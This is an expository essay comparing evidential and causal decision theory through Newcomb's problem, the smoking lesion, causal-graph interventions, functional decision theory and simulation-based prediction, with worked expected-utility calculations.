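# Evidential and Causal Decision Theory When a Predictor Punishes

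## What do the two theories say, and where do they disagree?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are rival accounts of how a rational agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Under EDT, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its performing that act. Under CDT, it should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The two rules pick the same act in most everyday choices, because what an act indicates usually matches what it causes. They can pick different acts when another agent has already predicted the choice and attached a reward or punishment to the prediction. The act is then evidence of what was predicted but cannot change it. Philosophers have argued over such cases since 1969, mostly through a puzzle about two boxes in which the predictor gives a reward.

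### Expected utility and credence

An agent's *credence* in a claim is how strongly it believes the claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The *utility* of an outcome is a number that represents how much the agent wants it. The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If each dollar has a utility of 1, taking a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

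Conditional probability, written P(X | Y), is the credence an agent gives to X supposing Y is true. It equals P(X and Y) divided by P(Y). For example, if an agent has credence 0.5 in a cloudy morning and 0.4 in a cloudy morning followed by rain, their credence in rain supposing the morning is cloudy is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, has an example of how the weighting can go wrong. A student wonders whether to study for an exam, and draws up a table of utilities:

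| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

She notices that not studying is better in both columns, since 5 is greater than 1 and −2 is greater than −8, and concludes that she need not study. This reasoning is bad because studying raises her chance of passing. Suppose she puts that chance at 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

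The student was trying to reason by *dominance*. One act dominates another if it has the better outcome in every state, provided that the act doesn't affect which state occurs. A dominant act is better whatever the probabilities are, so the agent can choose it without calculating. The student can't use dominance because her act affects whether she passes. Everyone agrees that she made a mistake, but defenders of EDT and CDT disagree about what it was, and each side accuses the other of making it too.

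### The two rules

An evidential theorist will say that the student's states were not *probabilistically* independent of her acts, because P(pass | study) differs from P(pass). A causal theorist will say that they were not *causally* independent, because studying helps cause a pass. Both diagnoses are true of the exam, and it makes no difference which one the student accepts.

Write S₁, S₂ and so on for the possible states of the world, and u(A, S) for the utility of doing A when the state is S. EDT then rates an act A by

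V(A) = P(S₁ | A) · u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) · u(A, S₂) + …

The weights are conditional on the act, so they can change from one act to the next, and the states need not be independent of the act at all. CDT rates the act by

U(A) = P(S₁) · u(A, S₁) + P(S₂) · u(A, S₂) + …

where the act has no influence on which of the states obtains. Here the weights are the agent's plain credences, the same for every act.

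In CDT, the student's studying can still matter, but the states must be better than "pass" and "fail". Suppose her credence is 0.2 that she would pass either way, 0.7 that she would pass only by studying, and 0.1 that she would fail regardless. Her decision tonight doesn't change which of these is true. Weighting by these credences gives 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, as before. David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, called a state of this kind a dependency hypothesis, since it specifies how outcomes depend on acts. In a passage that the statistician Radford Neal quotes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), Lewis insisted that the weights on such hypotheses be the unconditional credences, which is where CDT differs from EDT.

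Other causal theorists reach the same view through conditionals. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask what *would* happen if he performed each act, which is a different question from what is probably true if he *does* perform it. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a historical case. Suppose that Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944. Hitler used none, so something must have stopped him, perhaps sabotage. But if we ask what would have happened had Germany acquired them, the answer is that he would very likely have used them. In the first case, we keep what we know about how things turned out and revise the rest to fit. In the second, we change one event and consider what would have followed. EDT uses conditional probabilities, which fit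 "if he does", while CDT needs probabilities for "if he were to". A more recent version of CDT represents this second kind of supposition as an intervention on a causal graph, written do(a).

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that separates the two rules, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. A participant faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1 million or nothing. The participant may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already examined the participant and forecast the choice. The predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the participant to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the participant to take both. The participant knows all of this except the prediction, and wants as much money as possible.

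| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let R be the predictor's accuracy: the probability that the prediction is correct given the act actually chosen, and the same for both acts. Let utility be proportional to money. Suppose R = 0.9. Someone who takes one box then has a 0.9 chance of having faced a full box, and someone who takes both has a 0.1 chance. EDT gives

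V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

and the evidential agent takes one box by a wide margin.

For CDT, the million is in the box or it isn't, and nothing the participant does now affects which. Let p be the participant's credence that it is there. Then

U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

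Taking both yields $1,000 more for every value of p, because in each column of the table the lower row pays $1,000 more than the upper. This is the dominance argument. The comparison doesn't involve the accuracy R, so a better predictor never changes which act the causal agent prefers, though it may change what the agent expects to find in the box.

A causal agent convinced by the dominance argument thinks it best to take both boxes, even though she fully expects the predictor to have foreseen this and left her with only $1,000. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, the 1974 *Scientific American* column that Gardner gave over to Nozick's reply to readers, makes this point. Suppose a participant is certain that she will take both boxes from a predictor with R = 0.9, so her credence that the million is there is 0.1. EDT and CDT then both value taking both boxes at $101,000. They disagree about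 the value of taking one box, the act she is going to pass up. EDT values it at $900,000, because people who take one box have usually faced a full one, while CDT values it at $100,000, because leaving the thousand behind wouldn't make *her* box any likelier to be full.

Nozick printed a second table in that column, with the same payoffs under different headings:

| | Prediction correct | Prediction incorrect |
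|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates in this table. Many readers had objected that dominance reasoning is allowed only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. "The million is there" fails that condition, but "the prediction is correct" meets it, because its probability is R whichever act the participant chooses. The evidential theorist therefore has a principled reason to prefer the second table. The causal theorist has an equally principled reason to reject it, because the prediction has already been made and the participant's act determines whether it was correct, so the act affects these states. Each side can show that the other has broken its independence rule, but the two rules differ, so redrawing the table does not resolve the disagreement.

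### How accurate the predictor must be, and when it must predict

Nozick's predictor was almost certain to be right, and the puzzle can look as if it depends on some near-magical power. It doesn't. Write M for the million and K for the thousand. EDT favours one box when

R · M > K + (1 − R) · M

Moving the terms in M to one side gives (2R − 1) · M > K, so that

R > 1/2 + K / (2M) = 0.5 + 0.0005 = 0.5005

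The factor 2R − 1 is the chance of a full box given one-boxing, R, minus the chance given two-boxing, 1 − R. It measures how much evidence the act gives about whether the box is full. At R = 0.5 the predictor does no better than a coin toss, so the act gives no evidence and the evidential agent takes the extra thousand, as the causal agent does. Because the prize is so large, R only has to be slightly above 0.5 for the evidential agent to one-box instead.

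| R | EDT, one box | EDT, two boxes | EDT's choice | CDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | two boxes | two boxes |
| 0.5005 | 500,500 | 500,500 | either | two boxes |
| 0.6 | 600,000 | 401,000 | one box | two boxes |
| 0.9 | 900,000 | 101,000 | one box | two boxes |
| 0.99 | 990,000 | 11,000 | one box | two boxes |

A smaller prize raises the threshold at which EDT switches, but the two theories still conflict. If the opaque box could hold only ten times as much as the transparent one, the threshold would be R = 0.55, as Neal notes.

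R has to measure how well the predictor distinguishes participants who take one box from those who take both, and a high overall rate of correct predictions doesn't guarantee that. If 99 participants in 100 take one box, a predictor who fills the box every time is right 99 times in 100 without distinguishing between them. Let the accuracy be R₁ for those who take one box and R₂ for those who take both. By the same algebra, EDT favours one box when R₁ + R₂ exceeds 1.001. The predictor who always fills the box has R₁ = 1 and R₂ = 0, so the sum is 1, which is below the threshold.

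Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal, who also favours two boxes in the ordinary version, thinks Nozick was wrong about how people behave. Many later writers have worked with modest figures, and Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, uses 90%. However people behave, someone who follows EDT can't require near-certainty before taking one box. Ahmed and Huw Price argue for one-boxing because it has the better average return. They suppose a predictor who is right 95% of the time, but Neal points out that their argument works just as well at 51%.

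An imperfect predictor may be preferable. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would be possible only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. If, as functionalists hold, the right pattern of processing is enough for experience, the simulated participant would be conscious too. Anyone deliberating would then have to allow that they might *be* the simulation, whose choice does cause the box to be filled or left empty, and in that case CDT also recommends taking one box. A predictor who is right 90% of the time by using ordinary statistical differences between people avoids this complication. Neal thinks that someone with enough money and few ethical scruples could actually run the experiment, whereas Ahmed considers the problem science fiction that no real person will ever face.

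The timing of the prediction matters more than its accuracy. If the predictor could wait to see the choice before filling the box, taking one box would cause the million to be there, and CDT would recommend it as firmly as EDT does. The same holds, less obviously, if the predictor acts while the participant is still deciding, since her thinking might influence the prediction. Some readers who wrote to Gardner said they would try to settle on one box if the prediction came after they had begun to consider the problem, but would take both if it came before. A few of them hoped to settle on one box and then change their minds at the last minute. Neal therefore has the predictor fill the boxes first, then sends the participant to a separate room with pencil, paper and ample time. He objects to set-ups that allow a minute or less for deciding.

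Spohn, a philosopher whom Neal discusses, has argued that even this doesn't make the prediction come before the decision, because deliberation only reveals a view the participant already held. Neal answers that people do reconsider their views and come to quite different ones. That seems right, and it fits the problem, which requires only that the boxes stay as they are once deliberation begins.

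### What each side thinks the other has missed

Of the first 148 letters to Gardner's magazine that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. The rest proposed to cheat or rejected the problem as impossible. Nozick remarked that the two-boxers made almost no attempt to explain the one-boxers' error. The economist William Bamberger, an exception, wrote that the one-boxer compares the average payoff of people who take one box with that of people who take two, when the question is what each choice is worth to a given individual. Nozick saw that this does not resolve the difficulty, because one still has to say how that individual should work out the probability of each payoff.

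Nozick replied to the one-boxers with a parallel case. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died of a painful hereditary disease that strikes in the middle thirties, and the gene for it also inclines its carriers to scholarly pursuits. T did not have the gene. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he somewhat prefers graduate school whether or not he has the gene. But he reasons that choosing the academic life would be evidence that S was his father, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". Who his father was is already settled, and his choice of career changes only what he and others should believe about it. If dominance is sound here, Nozick argued, then a merely probabilistic link between acts and states can't by itself make it unsound in Newcomb's problem.

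Defenders of EDT have a good answer to medical cases like this one. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* sets it out for an imaginary gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. A person who feels the desire already has evidence of the gene. Smoking would add none, so EDT permits it. Similarly, the man already knows that he leans toward the academic life, so enrolling would tell him nothing more about his father. But this answer doesn't work for the boxes. In Neal's version, nothing the participant knows about herself, including which way she is leaning, should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy given her act. Her act therefore remains evidence of what was predicted, and EDT and CDT still conflict. Nozick warned that a parallel case cannot settle a hard one until someone explains why the hard one is hard.

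The best-known complaint against EDT comes from Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1988, a reprint of a 1981 paper). Lewis granted that the noncausal theory, which Richard Jeffrey had set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), was simple and elegant, but he thought that in Newcomb problems it commended "an irrational policy of managing the news". An agent who takes one box arranges to receive good news about a million dollars that the agent has no power to put in the box. J. Dmitri Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* likewise describes CDT as the advice to improve the world one is in, and EDT as the advice to give oneself good news about it.

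The charge is more concrete in a variant where the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the participant pays 100,000. An evidential agent should pay, as Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982, even though knowing the contents would make her choice easy. With R = 0.95, paying and then taking one box is worth 950,000 − 100,000 = 850,000. If she refuses, she will see the contents and take both boxes whatever they are. Refusing is therefore strong evidence that the opaque box is empty, and is worth only 51,000.

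*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a further argument for taking both boxes. Suppose a friend who wants the participant to do well has seen inside the opaque box. Whether it is empty or full, she will advise taking both. The participant knows this without hearing from her, so he may as well follow the advice now. This is another form of the dominance argument, and a committed evidentialist can resist it in the same way, by denying that someone who would prefer both boxes whatever he found in the opaque one must also prefer them before finding out. Still, the story makes it easier to see that this denial means going against advice the participant knows a well-informed friend would give.

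Evidentialists think that causal theorists have lost sight of what makes an act worth choosing. On Jeffrey's account, an act's desirability is the average desirability of the ways things might be if the agent performs it, weighted by the agent's credence in each state given the act, P(S | A). This is the act's evidential expected utility, so a follower of CDT must sometimes deliberately pick the less desirable of two acts. The argument is valid, but it shouldn't trouble a causal theorist much, because Jeffrey's account assumes the weighting that is in dispute. Evidentialists can add that conditional probability is well understood, whereas Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy altogether. They also argue that people who take one box get a better return on average, but causal theorists have long contested this argument.

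Ahmed extends the attack on CDT in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), describing a case in which, he argues, CDT violates the principles that motivated it. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, accepts that Newcomb cases support CDT and that Ahmed's examples support EDT, and concludes that neither theory is adequate as it stands. Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and James Joyce (in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, 1999) wrote the classic statements of CDT. Lewis acknowledged that many philosophers who understood the issues very well still disagreed with him about which choice was rational.

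## What does it mean to intervene on a choice?

CDT evaluates each act by what would happen if the agent performed it. Many recent causal theorists work this out using *causal graphs*, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. They imagine that something outside the situation sets the agent's act, then follow the arrows forward to see what changes. This gives CDT's usual answers in the usual cases. But the agent reaches for a box because of a decision, which comes from a disposition or a way of reasoning, and a good predictor knows something about the decision and its source. Whether CDT recommends taking one box or two can depend on whether the imagined intervention sets the physical movement, the decision, or the source of the decision.

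### Smoking observed and smoking imposed

In the *smoking lesion* problem, which Skyrms devised in 1980, smokers often get a fatal lung cancer, but smoking doesn't cause it. An arterial lesion causes both the cancer and a love of smoking, and the agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, attach numbers to the story. The cancer strikes 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth 1,000,000. The graph is

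smoking ← lesion → cancer

with further arrows from smoking and from cancer to the agent's utility. No arrow joins smoking to cancer. The lesion is their common cause, or what statisticians call a confounder.

To calculate anything, we also need to know how common the lesion is and how strongly it promotes smoking. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and that 90% of people with it smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. Then out of 1,000 people, 450 have the lesion and smoke, 50 have it but don't smoke, 50 don't have it but smoke, and 450 don't have it and don't smoke.

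Conditioning on smoking means looking only at the 500 smokers. Of these, 450 have the lesion, so about 446 will get cancer, a probability of 0.892. About 54 of the 500 abstainers will get cancer, a probability of 0.108.

Intervening is different. To apply do(smoke), we go back to all 1,000 people, delete the arrow from the lesion to smoking, and make everyone smoke. This gives nobody a lesion and cures nobody of one, so 500 people still have it. The number who get cancer is 495 + 5 = 500, a probability of 0.5. Making everyone abstain gives 0.5 as well. In symbols,

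P(cancer | smoke) = P(cancer | lesion) · P(lesion | smoke) + P(cancer | no lesion) · P(no lesion | smoke)

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = P(cancer | lesion) · P(lesion) + P(cancer | no lesion) · P(no lesion)

The two lines differ only in their weights. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the general rule that a graph splits the joint probability of its variables into one factor per variable, which is the probability of that variable given its direct causes. Here the factors are P(lesion), P(smoking | lesion) and P(cancer | lesion). An intervention on smoking drops P(smoking | lesion) and leaves the other two unchanged.

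Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the same operation with equations. Each variable has an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and random factors. To intervene on smoking, we delete its equation and replace smoking with the chosen value in the other equations. So making someone do what she would have done anyway leaves every other variable unchanged.

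An agent who considers herself a typical member of this population can use these figures as her credences. Under EDT, the expected value of smoking is 1,000 + 0.108 × 1,000,000 = 109,000 and that of abstaining is 892,000, so she should abstain. Under CDT, the values are 501,000 and 500,000, so she should smoke. The EDT calculation assumes that her cravings haven't already revealed the lesion, which defenders of EDT often deny. Most people who consider the case agree with CDT, because giving up cigarettes would not improve the health of her arteries.

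### The same cut in Newcomb's problem

The boxes have a very similar graph:

act ← disposition → prediction → contents of the opaque box

In the causal graph, the act and the contents of the box both have arrows to the payoff. Suppose half of 1,000 participants are disposed to take one box, each participant's disposition determines what she does, and the predictor reads dispositions correctly 90% of the time. Then 500 participants take one box, and 450 of them find it full. If we delete the arrow from disposition to act and make all 1,000 take one box, only 500 find it full, because the predictor still filled the boxes according to their dispositions.

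| | Conditional on the act | After intervening on the act |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, if the agent smokes | 0.892 | 0.5 |
| Cancer, if she abstains | 0.108 | 0.5 |
| Full box, if she takes one | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Full box, if she takes both | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Conditioning on the act preserves its correlation with the good or bad news, while intervening on the act removes it. After an intervention, the lesion is still correlated with cancer, at 99% against 1%, and the disposition with the prediction, at 90% against 10%. The act also keeps its direct effects, which are the pleasure of smoking in one problem and the extra $1,000 in the other. Only these effects still differ between the options, so CDT recommends smoking and taking both boxes. The 0.5 in the last two rows reflects the assumed mix of dispositions, and a participant who knew more about herself would replace it. Her new figure would be the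 same in both rows, so taking both boxes would still come out $1,000 ahead.

After the cut, the predictor is still right about dispositions nine times in ten, but it is right about acts only half the time. This is why MacDermott and colleagues say that an experiment to measure CDT's probabilities would have to assign acts at random, from outside, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen.

### Is a free choice an intervention?

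A person deliberating chooses for her own reasons, without an experimenter setting her choice. A causal theorist therefore has to explain why she should use the probabilities that an outside intervention would produce.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who made the do-operator standard, distinguishes watching a choice from making one. He calls a choice an *act* when an observer sees it from outside, as a product of the agent's beliefs, character and circumstances. The observer can predict an act and learn from it. Pearl calls the choice an *action* when the agent is still considering it as an option. An action is evidence of nothing, because the agent hasn't yet decided whether it will happen. A participant in front of the boxes is considering actions, so on this view she should cut the arrow into her choice.

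Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), drew a related distinction between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action to bring that event about, and argued that the two camps disagree mainly over which to do. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, reconstructs the reasoning by adding a node to the graph for the intervention. This node causes the act, has no causes of its own in the graph, and can set the act either way. Under the Causal Markov Condition, an axiom of graphical models, two variables can be correlated only if one causes the other, they share a common cause, or they both cause something already known. None of these links the new node to the prediction, so a participant who conditions on *intervening* to take both boxes learns nothing about the opaque one. She can use Jeffrey's formula, the one EDT uses, and still take both. Evidentialists and causal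 theorists would then accept the same rule and disagree only about whether choosing is a kind of intervening. Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016), took up the proposal and extended it to agents with crystal balls and to time travellers.

But the participant's choice has causes, and the predictor relies on them. In the model above, her disposition determines her act, and the predictor errs only because it reads dispositions imperfectly. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz points out that nothing in such a model could set the act independently of the disposition, so the model contains no interventions in the technical sense. The participant still has a decision to make, just as robots make decisions even though hardly anyone thinks they have a will outside the causal order.

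We could add an independent cause to the model, such as random electrical fluctuations in the muscles of her arm. These would break the correlation between her act and the prediction, as an intervention should. But she doesn't control them and they don't depend on what she wants, so it would be strange to rate each option by supposing that a muscle twitch had caused it.

Stern acknowledges that the participant can see herself as intervening only if she thinks the predictor can't foresee her choice. But she knows that it foresees most people's choices, and she has no reason to consider herself an exception. An interventionist can reply that a choice is genuine only if it is causally autonomous, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. The participant should then admit that she probably isn't making a genuine choice, but decide on the assumption that she is. This is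 consistent, but it bases her decision on a possibility that she should think unlikely.

Even an agent who was certain that she was intervening might not reach CDT's verdicts this way. Schwarz develops an example from Stern's earlier work. Suppose an agent divides her credence equally between a high and a low hypothesis about the underlying chances. If the high hypothesis is true, there is a 0.9 chance that she will intervene to smoke and a 0.9 chance that she will get cancer. If the low hypothesis is true, both chances are 0.1. The two events are independent under either hypothesis. But if she intervenes to smoke, she should raise her credence in the high hypothesis to 0.9, and her credence in cancer becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she doesn't intervene, it is 0.18. Someone who puts these figures into Jeffrey's formula will abstain because intervening to smoke is evidence of cancer,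 which CDT doesn't accept as a reason to abstain. Hitchcock avoids this difficulty by considering only agents who are certain of a single causal model.

Stern adds a case involving what he calls exotic evidence. An oracle has told a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do much better if their mothers smoked, because the other likely cause of low weight is a genetic condition more dangerous than the effects of smoking. Given what the oracle told her, taking up smoking would be evidence that the baby doesn't have the condition, even if she smoked by a perfect intervention, but this would give her no reason to start. The Causal Markov Condition allows smoking to be evidence here because smoking and the condition both cause low weight, which she already knows about.

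Stern proposes to solve the problem about chances by requiring that a genuine choice be equally likely to go any way open to the agent. She would then learn nothing from intervening about which hypothesis was true, and her credence in cancer would stay at 0.5. Stern finds the requirement attractive but does not assert that real choices meet it. The requirement is demanding for a participant whose choices a predictor can foresee nine times in ten.

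Schwarz suggests a simpler remedy, which is to return to Lewis's rule and weight each hypothesis by the agent's plain credence in it. In the example about chances, this gives cancer a probability of 0.5 whether or not she smokes. In Newcomb's problem, it gives the familiar dominance argument for taking both boxes, without deleting any arrow. He concludes that causal graphs are useful to CDT but interventions are redundant. This seems right, and it answers the complaint that CDT needs an uncaused will. The do-operator is a convenient way to calculate what would happen if the act were different, and an agent can use it without believing that her own choices are uncaused. She does need to know which things her choice leaves unchanged, and some philosophers dispute even this in Newcomb's problem.

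### Causation from the deliberating agent's point of view

Philosophers usually assume that rational choice depends on causal facts. For example, it makes sense to take aspirin for a headache because aspirin relieves headaches. In *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) consider the reverse order, in which "A causes B" might fundamentally mean that doing A is a sensible way for an agent to get B. They call this view subjectivism about causation, though they don't mean that an agent can make something a cause by believing it is one.

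Price and Liu take their main example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man finds that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to go on saying it, even though the letter was sealed the day before. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which turns the story into a Newcomb problem. Saving the tuppence is better whatever the envelope contains, but people who pay it get no bills. In 1954 Dummett called the relation quasi-causation, and by 1964 he was willing to call it backwards causation. If he was entitled to call it that, CDT recommends paying the tuppence and taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the graph would have an arrow from the act to the prediction, and an intervention on the act would leave that arrow in place.

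A causal theorist will object that causes can't come after their effects. Price and Liu reply with a dilemma. If she identifies causes by some test such as their order in time, she has to explain why rational action must always respect that test, and they use the "Click!" case to challenge her to do so. If she instead counts one thing as a cause of another when it makes sense to do the first for the sake of the second, she can't cite the causal facts to show that taking both boxes is rational, because settling those facts requires first settling what is rational. Price and Liu compare the demand to explain why causes should guide action to Lewis's demand that anyone who posits objective chances explain why knowledge of them should guide belief.

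Price and Liu don't want to redraw every graph. People who would otherwise have smoked, but abstain to lower their chance of cancer, carry the harmful gene as often as smokers do. They get cancer at the same rate and miss the pleasure of smoking. Both sides can see that this strategy fails before they agree about what causes what, so even a subjectivist will leave the smoking graph alone. Price and Liu claim a right to the extra arrow only in Newcomb's problem, where both sides agree that people who take one box end up richer.

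Their dilemma is a good argument against trying to settle the dispute by definition, but evidentialists can't settle it that way either. Suppose the predictor had worked from old library records. A participant who calls her choice a cause of those records gains no new way to influence them. On the subjectivist view, she has said only that taking one box is a sensible way to have had a favourable prediction, and she needs a separate reason to think so. Price and Liu's reason is that one-boxers get rich. Their reply is therefore only as strong as that argument, which causal theorists had rejected before anyone proposed the extra arrow.

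### Intervening on the disposition

CDT can favor one-boxing without any reinterpretation of causation if we intervene further up the graph, on the disposition instead of the act. In the Newcomb graph, arrows run from the disposition to both the act and the prediction, and setting the disposition leaves both arrows in place. A participant set to be a one-boxer then has a 0.9 chance of a full box and an expected $900,000, while one set to be a two-boxer expects $101,000. These figures match EDT's, but every arrow involved is an ordinary causal arrow running forward in time.

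Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, makes this move on behalf of CDT, after decades as what he calls an ardent two-boxer. He complains that most writers use "choice" for both the decision, meaning the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention, and the bodily act it produces. His model is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, forms the intention to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of misery but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the person drinks. At noon nobody has any reason to drink, which seems to make it impossible to form the intention sincerely the night before. Spohn thinks the puzzle confuses a decision at noon with a decision before midnight. The scientist asks for the earlier decision, which is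 worth making and causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. As he understands it, being decided includes refusing to reconsider.

Spohn draws Newcomb's problem with the decision as the common cause of the act and the prediction. The philosopher Ellery Eells had drawn a graph in which some hidden factor influences both the decision and the prediction, and had concluded that a self-aware agent should take both boxes. Spohn removes the hidden factor. Smoking can be modeled either way. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, as in Eells's graph, a person with the desire may as well smoke. If the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than cigarettes, as in Spohn's graph, she would do best not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

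Timing is a difficulty for Spohn, who has to say that the participant was committed before the prediction and only discovers this by deliberating, which Neal denies. Spohn compares her to people who have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the question, and he admits that this may be the weak part of his account. His argument also can't help a participant who deliberates and discovers that she was committed to two boxes all along, because the predictor has already responded to that commitment. His graph shows convincingly what kind of person it is best to be before the prediction, but most causal theorists already agreed about that and would happily take a pill beforehand that made them take one box.

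Others have placed the choice node elsewhere in the agent. The LessWrong forum post *Decision theory* considers making the node the physical circuitry between the agent's senses and actions, so that the circuitry can affect outside events as well as the act. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, uses graphs that combine causal arrows with other kinds of knowledge to conclude that the agent should take one box.

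### Intervening on the decision rule

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a theory that recommends both taking one box and smoking. Gibbard and Harper had argued that no rational agent could consistently do both, because in each problem the agent's act can't affect the process that settles whether she gets the million. Yudkowsky and Soares answer by comparing two binding commitments. A CDT agent would commit to taking one box if the commitment took effect before the prediction, since it would cause the box to be full. She would turn down a commitment not to smoke, however early it took effect, because it would do nothing for her health. So the problems differ in a way that matters to choice, although they look alike once the agent is standing in front of the boxes.

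*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is meant to capture this difference without any actual commitment. An FDT agent regards her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Two working calculators will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a competent predictor has a model of the agent's decision function, and that the model's output must match hers except where the model is in error. They call this *subjunctive dependence*. When an FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that the predictor's model of her did so too and that the box is probably empty, so she takes only one. A lesion contains no model of anybody's reasoning, so when she imagines smoking, she doesn't change her estimate of her chance of cancer, and she smokes.

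MacDermott and colleagues put this on a graph by giving each variable a second node for the mechanism that produces it. The mechanism behind the decision is the agent's *decision rule*, and it has an arrow to the mechanism behind the prediction:

act ← decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction

EDT conditions on the act, which is evidence about the rule and so about the prediction. CDT intervenes on the act, which removes the rule's influence on it. FDT intervenes on the rule, which affects the payoff through both the act and the prediction. Let D be the act, D̃ the rule, U utility and "obs" the agent's observations. EDT maximises E[U | D, obs], CDT maximises E[U | do(D), obs], and FDT maximises E[U | do(D̃)].

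The last formula omits "obs", which matters when both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the participant to take just that box on seeing it full. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, since the participant can see what they contain. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, participants who do this average $11,000, while those who had bound themselves to take only the second box when it is full would average $990,010. An agent who chooses a rule without conditioning on what she sees acts as if she had bound herself. This property is called *updatelessness*, and MacDermott and colleagues show that it accounts for FDT's behaviour in both versions of Newcomb's problem. A version of CDT that intervened on the rule and ignored observations would also recommend taking one box in both, using ordinary causal arrows.

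How much FDT differs from CDT in practice depends on how the predictor works, and predictors differ less sharply from lesions than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Neal describes a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in church, diet, reading and much else, and a predictor who reaches 80% accuracy using something like church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores. Those records don't compute the participant's decision function. The predictor has learned that certain kinds of people tend to choose one way, and the records are related to the choice much as the lesion is related to smoking. An FDT agent who imagines her reasoning reaching a different conclusion seems to have no reason to imagine different bowling scores as well. She would apparently take both boxes from such a predictor, even at an accuracy where EDT takes one. A defender of FDT could insist that subjunctive dependence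 covers this case too, but would then need to explain why it doesn't cover the lesion.

### When the predictor runs a simulation

At the opposite extreme, the predictor copies the participant's reasoning in full. Neal argues that the participant may then herself be the simulation, and he assigns her a credence of 0.5 that she is and 0.5 that she is the flesh-and-blood participant. On this argument, CDT recommends taking one box with the intervention made at the act, as usual.

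If she is the real participant, taking one box costs her $1,000, whatever the simulation did. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real box, and so gains the real participant $1 million, whatever the real participant goes on to do. The causal comparison is

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

Neither act dominates, because taking two boxes is better in one of her possible situations and taking one box is better in the other. EDT gives the same verdict but with a margin of 999,000 × R, which is about twice as large when the predictor is very accurate. The margin is larger because EDT includes what her choice indicates about the other copy's choice as well as what her choice causes.

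The result doesn't require an even split, since by the same arithmetic a causal agent should take one box whenever her credence that she is the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001. But she must care about the real participant. A simulation that expected to be switched off and cared only about itself would have no reason to prefer either choice, so an agent with those values should decide as if she were real, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who is never sure she isn't the real participant. The result also depends on functionalism about consciousness. If a perfect simulation would have no experiences, a conscious participant knows she isn't one, and Neal would treat the case like prediction from library records.

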